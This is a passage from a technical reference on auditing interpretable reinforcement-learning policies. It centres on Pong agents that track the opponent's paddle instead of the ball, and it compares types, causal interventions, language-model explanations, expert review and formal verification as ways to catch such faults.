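Units can also show that a claim does not follow from a given set of laws. A derivation may use only the constants in those laws, so we cannot add a new one to make the units match. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation contain one constant with units, G, and no power of G has the units of speed. The laws alone therefore cannot imply that an object must reach 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth's gravity. The derivation also needs the Earth's mass and radius. With the Moon's mass and radius, the same formula gives 2.4 kilometres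 per second.

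## A Pong program that watches the wrong paddle

A program can pass every unit check, contain no suspicious constant and still refer to the wrong thing. The best-documented case comes from Pong, an early video game in which two paddles, which move only up and down, hit a ball back and forth across the screen. A player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle, and the game ends when one side has 21 points. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

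To return the ball, a paddle has to be at the ball's height when the ball arrives. Many learned Pong policies rely on the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. Both are heights on the same screen, in the same unit.

### Named objects in place of pixels

Most agents that learn Atari games receive the screen as a grid of pixels. An object-centred agent instead receives a list of named objects with their coordinates, such as `Ball.x`, `Ball.y` and `Enemy.y`. Readable policies depend on such lists, because a test on the brightness of one pixel would mean little to a reader. INTERPRETER, the method that produced the fertiliser program, uses them for its game programs, as does SCoBots, the system that exposed the problem in Pong.

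Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built SCoBots as a series of stages. The system starts with the objects and their properties, which in the experiments came almost without error from the game's memory. Human-chosen functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distance along one axis. A small neural network learns to pick actions from these relations, and a decision tree then imitates the network. Each stage can use only what the previous stage passes on, so a person can inspect the policy at every step.

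### What the decision tree compared

Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for a position in Pong and found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The tree largely ignored the ball. They explained this seemingly strange strategy by studying the opponent, whose paddle the game moves up and down to follow the ball with a small delay.

To compare the two heights, they let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, and two rank-based measures gave 99.5% and 96.4%. Kohler and colleagues later put the correlation at 99.9%. With correlations this high, a policy that reads the wrong height will nearly always have the right value. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers on screen.

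They then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Agents trained on the normal game, both SCoBots and neural networks that saw pixels, dropped to the level of random play. The networks' importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a decision, had not revealed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that plays properly.

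In another variation, LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The agent can see everything, but the opponent's vertical position no longer tracks the approaching ball.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again fixed the problem. The new agents played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden, and their average score in the normal game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before. In a separate experiment, an extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

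### One test in six

INTERPRETER's Pong program has the same fault and is short enough to print. It scored 15.5. The table below gives the conditions from the published listing and starts at test A.

| Test | Condition | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.59` | go to B | go to D |
| B | `Ball.x <= -0.61` | RIGHT | go to C |
| C | `Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.81` | LEFT | NOOP |
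| D | `Ball.x <= 0.05` | go to E | go to F |
| E | `Enemy.y <= 0.25` | LEFT | RIGHT |
| F | `Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20 and Player.y - Ball.y > -0.43` | RIGHT | NOOP |

The coordinates are rescaled pixel positions, and NOOP means "do nothing". The other action names are misleading, since a Pong paddle cannot move sideways. Kohler and colleagues explain in a note on another program for the same game that LEFT moves the paddle down and RIGHT moves it up.

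Only test E uses the opponent. The program reaches it when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half and the agent's paddle is not far above the ball. According to a reading made for this reference, the agent then moves down if the opponent is high and up if the opponent is low. The listing doesn't show why this works, but the agent may need room to swing back and catch the ball with the end of its paddle. Delfosse and colleagues note that only the outer three pixels at each end of the 16-pixel paddle produce a shot sharp enough to beat the opponent.

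In the normal game, the opponent's height is a good substitute for the ball's. Against the lazy opponent, test E depends on where the ball was when the opponent hit it. If the ball leaves from near the top and moves steeply down, the program acts as if the ball were still near the top.

Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` and changed nothing else. Without retraining, the edited program did as well as before in the normal game and no longer lost performance against the lazy opponent. Keeping the threshold at 0.25 works as long as the two coordinates have about the same scale.

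This is a success for readability. Delfosse and colleagues found the fault by reading one path through a tree, and they describe it as previously unknown, although researchers had trained agents on Pong for about a decade. The INTERPRETER program is weaker evidence that readability exposes faults, because Kohler and colleagues already knew what to look for, but it shows how easy a repair can be. Their ranking of the program's inputs by importance also shows why the whole program matters. The vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball ranks first, so someone who saw only the ranking would have concluded that the program relied on the right object.

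### Wrong, but not senseless

Test E checks whether the opponent's paddle is above a certain line on the screen. It compares two heights, and doubling every coordinate and threshold would not change the program's decisions. The test is therefore semantically coherent, unlike the fertiliser program's subtraction of days from kilograms of nitrogen, but it refers to the wrong object.

A mistake is easier to correct when the expression containing it makes sense. Anyone who understands test E can compare it with what the game requires and replace the wrong name with the right one. No such substitution would fix nitrogen minus days, because there is no quantity on a farm that the expression was meant to represent.

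But a meaningful mistake is also easier to miss. A reader who knows nothing about maize can see that subtracting days from kilograms is suspicious. `Enemy.y <= 0.25` doesn't look suspicious, and it could well belong in a good program, since a player might watch the opponent to aim past it. A reader has to know what the test is for to recognise the fault. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk had the same kind of fault. Asthma was a meaningful input with a real association, and only people who knew how hospitals treated those patients could see the danger.

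### What types could have ruled out

A search can check types as well as units. Types are a more general kind of label, and programmers use them to stop a program from, say, multiplying a name by a date. David Montana brought them to genetic programming in the 1990s with strongly typed genetic programming, which replaces Koza's requirement that every function accept every value. The strict-types method in the clinic experiment is a similar approach.

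Before the search starts, a person declares a type for each input and constant. For each function, the person also declares which types it accepts and which type it returns. A set of declarations for Pong might look like this:

- `Player.y`, `Ball.y` and `Enemy.y` are vertical positions, and `Ball.x` is a horizontal position.
- Subtraction takes two vertical positions and returns a vertical distance.
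- A comparison takes two values of the same type and returns true or false.
- "If" takes a true-or-false value and two actions, and returns an action.

The finished program must return an action, so the search starts with a component that returns one and fills each empty slot with a component of the type declared for that slot. Crossover and mutation may replace a branch only with another branch of the same type.

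Under these declarations, `Enemy.y` can replace `Ball.y` anywhere, because both are vertical positions. This rule permits the fault, but it also permits Kohler and colleagues' repair.

Stricter declarations are possible. The table, worked out for this reference, shows how four of them would treat three expressions from the program.

| Declaration | `Player.y - Ball.y` | `Ball.x - Ball.y` | `Enemy.y <= 0.25` |
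|---|---|---|---|
| all coordinates have one type | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| horizontal and vertical positions have different types | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| each object's height has its own type | rejected | rejected | accepted, if constants can have that type |
| the paddle may respond only to the ball and itself | accepted | accepted | rejected |

Giving x and y separate types would reject only the harmless expression, `Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20`. If both axes have the same scale, this expression checks which side of a diagonal line the ball is on, which is reasonable for a ball that moves diagonally. Giving each object's height its own type would be worse, because it would forbid comparing the paddle's height with the ball's, which the game requires, and could still accept the faulty test.

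Only the last declaration rules out the fault, and it amounts to choosing for the search which object matters. After reading the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made the same choice by deleting the opponent.

A designer who knew Pong could have prevented this fault without knowing about it. Anyone who has played the game knows that the paddle has to meet the ball, and could declare a "height to intercept" that only the ball can supply. This takes little work for a simple game, but the designer would have to do it before seeing any problem, and repeat it for every other pair of inputs that the search might confuse. The declaration could also exclude good play, because an agent that is not allowed to use the opponent's height cannot aim the ball away from the opponent's paddle.

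People who know a game can still specify the wrong reward. For a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the player's horizontal distance to the two flags of the next gate, to make the skier pass between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. The reward used meaningful distances to the right objects but did not encourage the skier to keep moving, so the researchers added another reward for speed.

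An invariance constraint would have the same problem. It could require the agent's move to stay the same when only the opponent's height changes. Unlike a requirement about units or list order, this one depends on a fact about Pong that someone has to supply.

### Named coordinates made the mistake easier

An experiment with six kinds of input suggests that giving a Pong agent named objects steers it away from the right one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the normal game, where all of them reached the maximum score of 21, and then changed the opponent. Four of the inputs were images in which software had removed the background and kept only the objects, in more or less detail. The table leaves out two of these, which gave results much like the plain rectangles.

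| Input | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary pixels | −4.38 | – |
| image showing only the objects | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| image with a plain rectangle for each object | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| list of named coordinates | −21.00 | −20.88 |

The agents with named coordinates lost every point against the lazy opponent and did worse than those with ordinary pixels. Blüml and colleagues attribute the good results for images to the fact that image-processing networks start by combining nearby parts of the picture. When the agent returns the ball, the ball is next to its own paddle and the opponent is on the far side of the screen. A list of coordinates has no such layout. The names `Ball.y` and `Enemy.y` help a person read the result, but the learning algorithm receives only two columns of nearly identical numbers.

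They therefore dispute the claim that solving the Pong problem requires a symbolic list of objects. Their results support the view that the fault can be prevented without one, but a reader trying to find the fault would still have nothing to inspect in an image-based network.

### Simpler versions of Atari games

Pong is one game, and its opponent is unusually predictable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in 17 Atari games. Their software, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting its memory while the game runs. For LazyEnemy, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and holds the opponent in place whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

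Most of the changes were meant to make the games easier or leave their difficulty the same. To check this, the researchers recruited more than 120 people, who practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a changed version. The table gives scores for some of the games before and after the change. The last column covers the two kinds of agent that received named coordinates, a neural network and SCoBots.

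| Game and change | People | Pixels | Objects-only image | Named coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 87 → 87 and 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 38 → 38 and 21 → 21 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 0 and 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 2,821 → 60 and 1,931 → 70 |
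| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 5,195 → 281 | 4,583 → 210 and 3,620 → 90 |

New colours did not affect the agents with named coordinates. Most agents, whatever their input, failed when objects moved differently or were in different positions. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a road. With all the cars parked, the crossing is trivial, yet some agents that had been nearly perfect in traffic never got across.

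In Pong, the score of the agent given pixels fell from 18 to −15 against the lazy opponent, while the score of the agent given the objects-only image fell from 18 to 12. That six-point loss is larger than in the earlier experiment, where an agent with the same kind of input lost one point. IMPALA, an agent that also takes pixels but has a more elaborate network, fell only from 9 to 6. People improved from −15.2 to −12.2, but they were beginners who lost badly in both versions, so the comparison is about how players adapt to a change, not how well they play.

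SCoBots was the most robust overall. Its scores fell by 20% on average, and by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people also played. Some of this robustness may come from human choices, because people can select SCoBots' inputs for each game, as they did when they removed the opponent from its inputs in Pong.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Readable programs support this conclusion for Pong, but it is less certain for the other games. The results for people show that a road full of parked cars is not a harder task, but an agent could fail there because it had never seen a parked car, not because it had confused one object with another. A readable policy could help distinguish these explanations in a way that a score cannot, because a reader can see which objects the policy uses.

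### Looking for causes

The ball's height determines where the opponent goes, but the opponent's height has no effect on where an approaching ball will arrive. A system given this causal information could reject test E without a special type. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach because describing a game in terms of objects does not remove the correlation between the ball and the opponent.

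The COMET system tries to recover a game's update rules. It records about 8,000 steps of a person playing, along with the contents of the game's memory. PySR, a formula-search program, then looks for an equation that predicts each object's position from the memory, and for equations that predict how the relevant memory cells change. A language model names the cells. For Pong, COMET correctly found the cells that hold the ball's horizontal and vertical speed.

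COMET also made a mistake much like the one it was built to prevent. In the game's actual rule, the opponent moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. In COMET's equation, the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. The two rules agree most of the time, and PySR selected the equation because it is simpler. The ball's and the opponent's speeds are both vertical and have the same unit, so neither a unit check nor an ordinary type check would have prevented COMET from using one for the other.

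In Freeway, COMET needed the number −1 and used a memory cell that held −1 throughout the recorded game. The cell changes to 0 only when the game is over. The search for clinic rules had similarly used the cost ratio in place of the constant 0.1.

Dillies and colleagues propose to catch such errors by intervention, changing one quantity and watching what follows. Suppose the ball is well above the opponent and someone reverses the ball's vertical speed so that it starts to fall. Under the real rule, the opponent keeps moving up towards the ball, but COMET's equation makes it turn around at once. The researchers intervened by hand, and when they changed the Freeway cell, the cars drove on at the same speed. They had not yet built interventions into COMET, and they suggest that a language model could also choose the more sensible rule.

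Interventions require less foresight than fine-grained types. The Pong program uses only four quantities, so a tester could disturb each one in turn without first suspecting any of them. LazyEnemy is one such intervention, although researchers designed it after they had found the fault. The tester still has to interpret the result. If the score drops when the opponent is frozen, the agent might only have been aiming away from the opponent, but that doesn't explain why an agent can no longer return the ball.

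The method also needs an environment that people can change at will. COMET has access to a game's entire memory and can rerun the game as often as needed. To test the pneumonia model this way, a hospital would have to withhold intensive treatment from patients with asthma.

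## What readers, language models and formal checkers catch

Delfosse and colleagues found the fault in Pong by reading one path through a decision tree and noticing that it looked strange. They were specialists examining their own system, so we can't infer from their success how often other readers would notice a senseless step. Published assessments of readable programs mostly measure easier things, such as whether a program is short or looks clear. The fertiliser program, which subtracts days from kilograms of nitrogen, would have done well on most of them.

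### Nineteen practitioners and four Pong policies

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies, one from INTERPRETER and three from rival methods. The participants scored each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could tell which inputs mattered, whether they could follow how the policy used them, how much they trusted it, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER's program got the highest scores on all four.

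INTERPRETER's entry, a short block of Python, had weak competition. One rival policy added up dozens of coordinates, each multiplied by a decimal, then squared or cubed the sum. Another was a list of rules too long for one screen. The runner-up had nine weighted logic rules, one of which applied when one ball was above another, although Pong has only one ball.

Participants were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, only to understand the principle behind each one. They were not asked to predict a move or find a fault, although the INTERPRETER program on the form had a faulty test, `Enemy.y <= 0.25`, which uses the wrong paddle. The form explained trust as being able to check that a policy "selects the correct action for the correct reasons". A participant who noticed the fault had checked the reasons and might have given a high trust rating for that, but one who missed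 it might have given the same rating.

The fertiliser program has five tests in the same format, so it would probably have scored well on the first two questions. A careful reader might have trusted it less after seeing `nitrogen - days_planting`, but the study did not require careful reading. Even the agronomist who reviewed it approved only its ranking of inputs, not its subtractions. Kohler and colleagues call their user study limited and recommend testing people outside machine learning.

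### Bytes and microseconds

User studies are expensive, so some researchers measure the program instead. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared about 40,000 policies without human participants. They used a policy's time per decision as a proxy for the effort of working out that decision by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. A large decision tree can still be quick, because each decision follows only one path.

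They first rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison spelled out. Without this step, the times mostly reflect the software rather than how easy the policy is to follow. In the earlier INTERPRETER experiments, the same trees with 64 tests took 236 microseconds per decision in a standard software library but 79 microseconds as Python programs.

After the rewriting, the measures agreed with some results of earlier user studies. Trees did better than neural networks on time, although small networks could do better than trees on size. The policy type that best balanced reward and simplicity depended on the task. It was a tree in Pong and a small neural network in a spacecraft-landing game.

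Neither measure depends on what a program is about. The inputs in the paper's example are named `s[0]` and `s[1]`, and giving the fertiliser program's inputs such names would shorten its first test from 33 characters to 20. Writing out the hidden constant of 1 kg/ha per day would make the program easier to question, but it would also worsen the program's score by adding six characters and a multiplication to each test that uses the date.

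### Explaining a program so that a model can rebuild it

A language model can also stand in for the reader. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed the LINT score, which they calculate in four steps:

1. A language model receives a program and a description of its programming language. It explains the program in plain English, without going line by line.
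2. Another copy of the model checks the explanation for programming jargon and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. A further copy, which sees the explanation but not the program, writes a new program from it.
4. The researchers compare the behaviour of the two programs. They make five attempts at rebuilding and keep the best result.

They tested the score on programs deliberately written to be hard to read. For ten common tasks in C, such as sorting a list, GPT-4 rebuilt every ordinary program perfectly. It failed completely on ten winners of a confusing-code contest that performed the same tasks.

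A second test used MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources and build armies. The researchers made programs harder to read by adding lines that had no effect. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

| Programs | Unchanged | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by automated search | 94.5% | 86.6% (10 lines) | 73.2% (23 lines) |
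| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% (38 lines) | 85% (71 lines) |

For the programs found by search, a different program picked at random from the same set would have matched 73.3% of actions. On this measure, 23 useless lines made the explanation worthless.

LINT therefore detects clutter, and it would probably have penalised the bin-packing program c12 for its branches that never matter. It would not have penalised the fertiliser program, because the instructions allow numbers in the explanation. Without having to say why the subtraction makes sense, a model could write "take the nitrogen applied so far, subtract the days since planting, and do nothing unless the result is below −17.5", and another model could rebuild the test exactly from that sentence.

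A rebuilt program can also match the original's behaviour after losing part of its logic. In one published example, the original gives training workers priority over everything else by putting it in an inner loop. The rebuilt version puts it in the main loop, where other spending could come first. The two behaved identically by the researchers' measures because a player cannot afford anything else early in the game.

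Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard. They also warn against using LINT as a search target, because the explaining model might then convey a program without making it understandable.

### Explanations that describe the subject instead of the program

Some researchers use language models to explain programs to people. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) gave ChatGPT workshop scheduling rules that genetic programming had evolved and asked it to analyse them. They argue that such explanations make the rules transparent and build trust. They planned to assess the explanations for clarity and fidelity to the rules, but report no ratings.

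In the published output, ChatGPT misdescribes a long rule built from six inputs, an error that anyone can check. It gives the rule as its example under a heading about due dates and slack (the time a job has to spare), and says that it "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". The rule includes transport time, but neither slack nor the due date. Its other five inputs are the processing times of the current and next operations, the number of operations a job has left, and the length and workload of the queue.

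Another example is the rule `(- MWT W)`, which subtracts a job's weight (1, 2 or 4, depending on its importance) from the time a machine has been waiting. ChatGPT explains that the rule favours jobs on machines with more idle time, but does not mention that it subtracts an importance from a time. The explanation may also be wrong. A workshop needs one rule to choose a machine for each job and another to choose each machine's next job. The weight is the same for every option when choosing a machine for a job, and the waiting time is the same for every option when choosing a machine's next job. By this reference's own reasoning, `(- MWT W)` used alone therefore always ranks the options by only one of its two inputs, and idle time has no influence if the rule chooses the next job.

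A third rule subtracts the number of operations in the queue from itself, which always gives 0, and multiplies another expression by the result. ChatGPT writes that this rule balances waiting time, job weight and remaining work, and does not mention the zero.

Kohler and colleagues had discussed a method that asks a language model to explain policies made of polynomials. They suspected that the explanations came more from what the model had learned about the task than from the polynomials. The slack example fits that suspicion. A scheduling textbook would discuss slack, so a model that has learned the subject can easily write about it whether or not the rule uses it.

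EvoSpeak used an old version of ChatGPT, and a current model might well detect the missing variable. But a stronger model has also learned more about scheduling, so a plausible explanation would still not show whether it came from the program or from that knowledge. One test is to change the program without changing its apparent purpose, for example by swapping two input names, and see whether the explanation changes accordingly. LINT offers another check, since a rule rebuilt from the slack explanation would probably use slack and make different choices. It can therefore expose a false explanation, though it accepts a true explanation of a senseless program.

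### Three experts read routing code

The assessment closest to a real audit comes from vehicle routing, the problem of planning the shortest possible delivery routes. In *VRPAgent* (Hottung, Berto and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote parts of a program that repeatedly removes a few customers from their routes and puts them back one at a time, each where it adds the least distance. The generated code decides which customers to remove and in what order to put them back. On average, the program beat SISRs, a leading method designed by people, by 0.09% to 0.33%.

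Three experts with 18, 15 and 8 years' experience of writing such methods reviewed the best code for each of three versions of the problem. They considered whether it was readable, coherent and maintainable, whether it contained new ideas, and whether they understood why it worked well. They found the code easy to follow and its criteria sensible. One reviewer wrote that the code for deliveries with time windows "can be considered interpretable".

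All three experts were co-authors of the paper. They also read a cleaned-up version, in which a language model had added comments and divided the code into functions. Hottung and colleagues say that the review is not a scientific study and that they cannot fully answer how the code achieves its results. The published reviews describe what the code does and which ideas it borrows, but they don't explain why it beats SISRs. The two outside experts who examined c14 had no such comments, and they gave up trying to explain it from its text.

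"Coherence and soundness" is the only criterion in these four assessments that could have counted directly against nitrogen minus days. The experts could have applied it at several points in the routing code, because some of the code's scores for ordering customers combine different kinds of quantity. Hottung and colleagues also removed individual scores and measured the effect. The table shows five of these scores, with percentages calculated for this report.

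| Score | What it combines | Change in cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| demand and distance from the depot | a load and a length | −0.005%, not significant |
| mostly distance, with some demand | a length and a load | +0.023% |
| prize and distance | a reward and a length | −0.009% |
| end of time window minus earliest arrival | a time and a distance treated as a time | −0.002%, not significant |
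| start of time window plus half its width | two times | +0.055% |

None of the experts objects to any of these combinations, and two are easy to defend. The prize score belongs to a version of the problem where the planner weighs prizes against distance travelled, so the problem sets an exchange rate between them. Treating distance as time makes sense if every vehicle travels at the same known speed.

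Adding demand to distance is harder to justify, since demand is measured in crates and distance in kilometres. But the code draws new weights for this sum at random, and an expert could reasonably see it as a way to vary the order of customers. The experts may therefore have said nothing because they judged the mixture harmless. They might have been stricter about a program that decides how much fertiliser to buy.

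The removal experiments showed more clearly than the reviews which parts matter. Of the ten ordering scores in the time-window code, only the last one in the table made a significant difference. Hottung and colleagues describe it as favouring customers whose windows start early and are narrow. It can be described more simply as the window's midpoint, since it adds half the window's width to its start. The code therefore sometimes orders customers by these midpoints, a rule that a dispatcher could understand at once.

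Removing either of two other scores, one of them the prize score in the table, seemed to improve the results slightly. But Hottung and colleagues made 33 such comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance.

Experienced people also miss unit errors in code they write themselves. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds while another read the numbers as newton-seconds, which are about 4.45 times smaller. A check on units would have caught the error, but a check on dimensions alone would not, because both units measure impulse. We can't infer from one accident how common such errors are or how often reviewers catch them. According to research that Bashir and colleagues cite, there is also no good general measure of how well people understand ordinary code.

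### Proving things about a senseless program

If readers are this unreliable, perhaps an audit should not depend on their understanding. A user may not care whether a subtraction makes sense as long as the program can never do certain harmful things. Formal verification can rule those out by proving that a statement about the program holds for every permitted input, including untested ones.

The fertiliser program is a good example. Suppose a farmer wants a guarantee that it will never apply an excessive amount of nitrogen over a season. Let N be the nitrogen applied so far in kg/ha and d the number of days since planting, both whole numbers. The following proof was worked out for this reference:

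1. The program fertilises only if N − d is below −17.5, so N is at most d − 18 just before any dose.
2. The largest dose is 54, so N is at most d + 36 just after it.
3. On days without a dose, N stays the same and d grows, so the limit still holds.

By harvest on about day 133, the total cannot exceed 169 kg/ha, whatever the weather, crop or growth stage. The proof relies on the senseless subtraction, because it stops the program from fertilising when the total is already high. If a farmer had applied 60 kg/ha at planting, the expert's schedule would bring the total to 176, but the program could not take it past 169.

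Testing can also bound the risk without anyone understanding the program. If the program makes a mistake in a fraction p of seasons, the probability of seeing no mistakes in n independent seasons is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. After 300 seasons without a mistake, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that mistakes occur in fewer than about 1% of seasons like those tested.

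A third option is to put the program inside a system that limits the damage it can do. In VRPAgent, the generated code only chooses which customers to remove from the routes and the order in which to put them back. A human-designed program then reinserts them and keeps the routes feasible, so a senseless score can make a route longer but cannot overload a van.

These are strong arguments. Airlines and hospitals rely on many things their staff could not explain in detail, and a proof about every possible input is better evidence than a reader's impression that a program is sensible.

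### From racing cars to lunar landers

Researchers have promoted learned programs partly because they are easier to verify than neural networks. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), an early example, describes a search for short programs to drive a simulated racing car. A person supplied a sketch, a template that limited the programs to a standard type of engineering controller, and the search looked for one that drove like a trained neural network. The programs scored lower than the networks but drove more smoothly and adapted better to new tracks.

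The printed program for acceleration uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. With r for the latest engine speed, it computes

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − r) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous r − r)

where a gap is the target minus a reading. The target is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. In words, the program speeds the engine up when it is below the target, slows it down when it is above, and resists sudden changes.

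Verma and colleagues report that existing verification software could check several properties of their programs. The printed formula shows why this is feasible. If engine speed always lies between 0 and 1, the output is highest when the previous reading was 1 and the latest is 0, and lowest when these are reversed. It therefore stays between −51.2 and 50.6, according to a calculation made for this reference. The proof uses only the coefficients and the input range, so it would be equally valid if r measured tyre temperature instead of engine speed.

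The programming language also had a type system, which could reject a program that referred to a sensor reading older than any the system had stored. The type system distinguished single values from histories of readings, but that distinction alone does not stop a program from adding an engine speed to a position. The template even allowed conditions that compare a weighted sum of any sensors with zero.

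Later studies have examined how much work verification takes. In the 2025 comparison of 40,000 policies, Kohler and colleagues describe one way to check a policy for landing a spacecraft. The user specifies a range of situations, such as all those close to the ground, and an action that would be dangerous there, such as firing an engine that pushes the craft down. Software then searches that range for a situation where the policy would choose that action. If it proves that none exists, the policy is safe in this respect.

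Kohler and colleagues measured verification times with 500 random queries for each task and found that larger neural networks took longer to verify. They tested only networks because trees need different software, so the times would not have been comparable. Random queries are suitable for measuring speed, but a proof about a random range of situations is unlikely to be useful. Kohler and colleagues say that designing queries that cover all the risks is an open problem.

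The fertiliser program would not have scored badly on verification time, because each of its tests compares the difference between two quantities with a number. Verification software handles such comparisons easily, whatever the quantities are.

### Properties that nobody wrote down

A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state. The table lists five properties that a person could check for the fertiliser program, with answers worked out for this report.

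| Property | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| It never applies more than 54 kg/ha in a day. | yes |
| It never fertilises in the first 17 days after planting. | yes |
| The season's total never exceeds 169 kg/ha by day 133. | yes |
| It never fertilises after day 130. | no |
| Extra nitrogen at planting never brings a dose forward. | no |

The fourth property shows what verification can add to testing. The simulated seasons did not reveal the late dose for a failed crop, but verification software would quickly find it. An agronomist could easily have proposed this property without seeing the program, because fertilising just before harvest is wasteful.

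People are much less likely to think of the last property, which compares two seasons that differ only in what the farmer did at planting. For a schedule based on dates, it would seem too obvious to check. A reader who sees that the first line subtracts days from nitrogen, and wonders what happens when the nitrogen changes, has a reason to check it. Testing has the same limitation, because three hundred perfect seasons without extra nitrogen don't show what the program will do on a farm that applies some at planting, where its first dose may come early every season.

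Someone also has to specify which situations are possible for the verification software. For example, before any fertiliser has gone on the field, the program can only give a dose of 27 kg. Without further information, the software would reject this claim, because the program returns 35 kg for a grain weight of −20 kg/ha. A person who knows that `grain_weight` is a weight can rule that case out by adding that it cannot be negative. If the input were named `s[3]`, they would first have to find out what it stood for.
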